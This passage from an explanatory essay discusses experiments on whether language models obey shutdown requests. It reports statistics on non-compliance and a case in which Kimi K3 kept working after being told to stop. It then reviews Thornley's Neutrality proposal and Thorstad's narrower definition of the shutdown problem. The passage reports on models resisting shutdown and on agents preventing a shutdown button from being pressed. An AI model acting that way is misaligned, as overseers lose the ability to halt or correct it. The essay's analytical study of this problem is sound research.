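Without the check, the models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably were often the easiest to stop with a fake one. A high rate of non-compliance can therefore reflect sensible suspicion as well as a wish to keep working. On these tasks, models called the request suspicious in 39% of the non-compliant responses in the main trials and put the task first in 22%. On another set of coding tasks, they gave no reason in more than half of the non-compliant responses.

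Suspicion doesn't explain every case. In recorded sessions with real developers, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. The wording of some instructions to stop also backfired. When Kimi K3 received an instruction to stop because the token budget was nearly exhausted, it replied that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

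These results measure behaviour and don't identify the preference behind it. A model that valued finishing its task, one that misread the request and one with no stable preference could all produce the same rate. To look for a preferential gap, researchers would have to vary what the model gained by stopping or continuing, and see whether small changes affected its choice.

The trials also test only whether a model obeys a shutdown request it has already received, whereas Neutrality concerns what an agent does to make such a request more or less likely. If a run's length is measured up to the arrival of the shutdown signal, an agent that keeps working after the signal has a run of the same length as one that stops. Neutrality then gives the agent no reason to stop, so designers would have to train obedience separately or use a signal that cuts off the agent directly.

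### A narrower shutdown problem

Thorstad argues that the usual definition of the shutdown problem is too broad for the arguments it supports. He replaces the button with any request to shut down and specifies the circumstances in which the agent should comply, because different behaviour may be desirable in different situations. For arguments about existential risk, these are the circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

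The change makes the existing evidence look weaker. None of the maths problems in Schlatter and colleagues' experiment could have caused significant harm, let alone a catastrophe. The theoretical argument also needs more support, since a catastrophe would interfere with many of the goals an agent might have. An agent that placed some value on human welfare could have a strong reason to accept shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake, even if it sometimes ignored a request to abandon a coding task.

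Thorstad also questions how much Thornley's first theorem shows. His dog drops things it finds on walks when he asks, although it would otherwise prefer to eat them. He distinguishes such conditional preferences from the unconditional ones that agents act on in the theorem. A conditional preference can explain why an agent obeys a request. But the agents in the 2015 paper also preferred to shut down once somebody had pressed the button, and they still had a reason to prevent the press. To solve that part of the problem, the agent's preferences would also have to rule out interfering beforehand.

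Thorstad's definition is a better test of whether the shutdown problem supports claims about existential risk. It helps designers less, because they can't list in advance every situation in which an agent's actions would be catastrophic. If they leave that judgement to the agent, its obedience depends on the same model of the world that may have caused its mistake.
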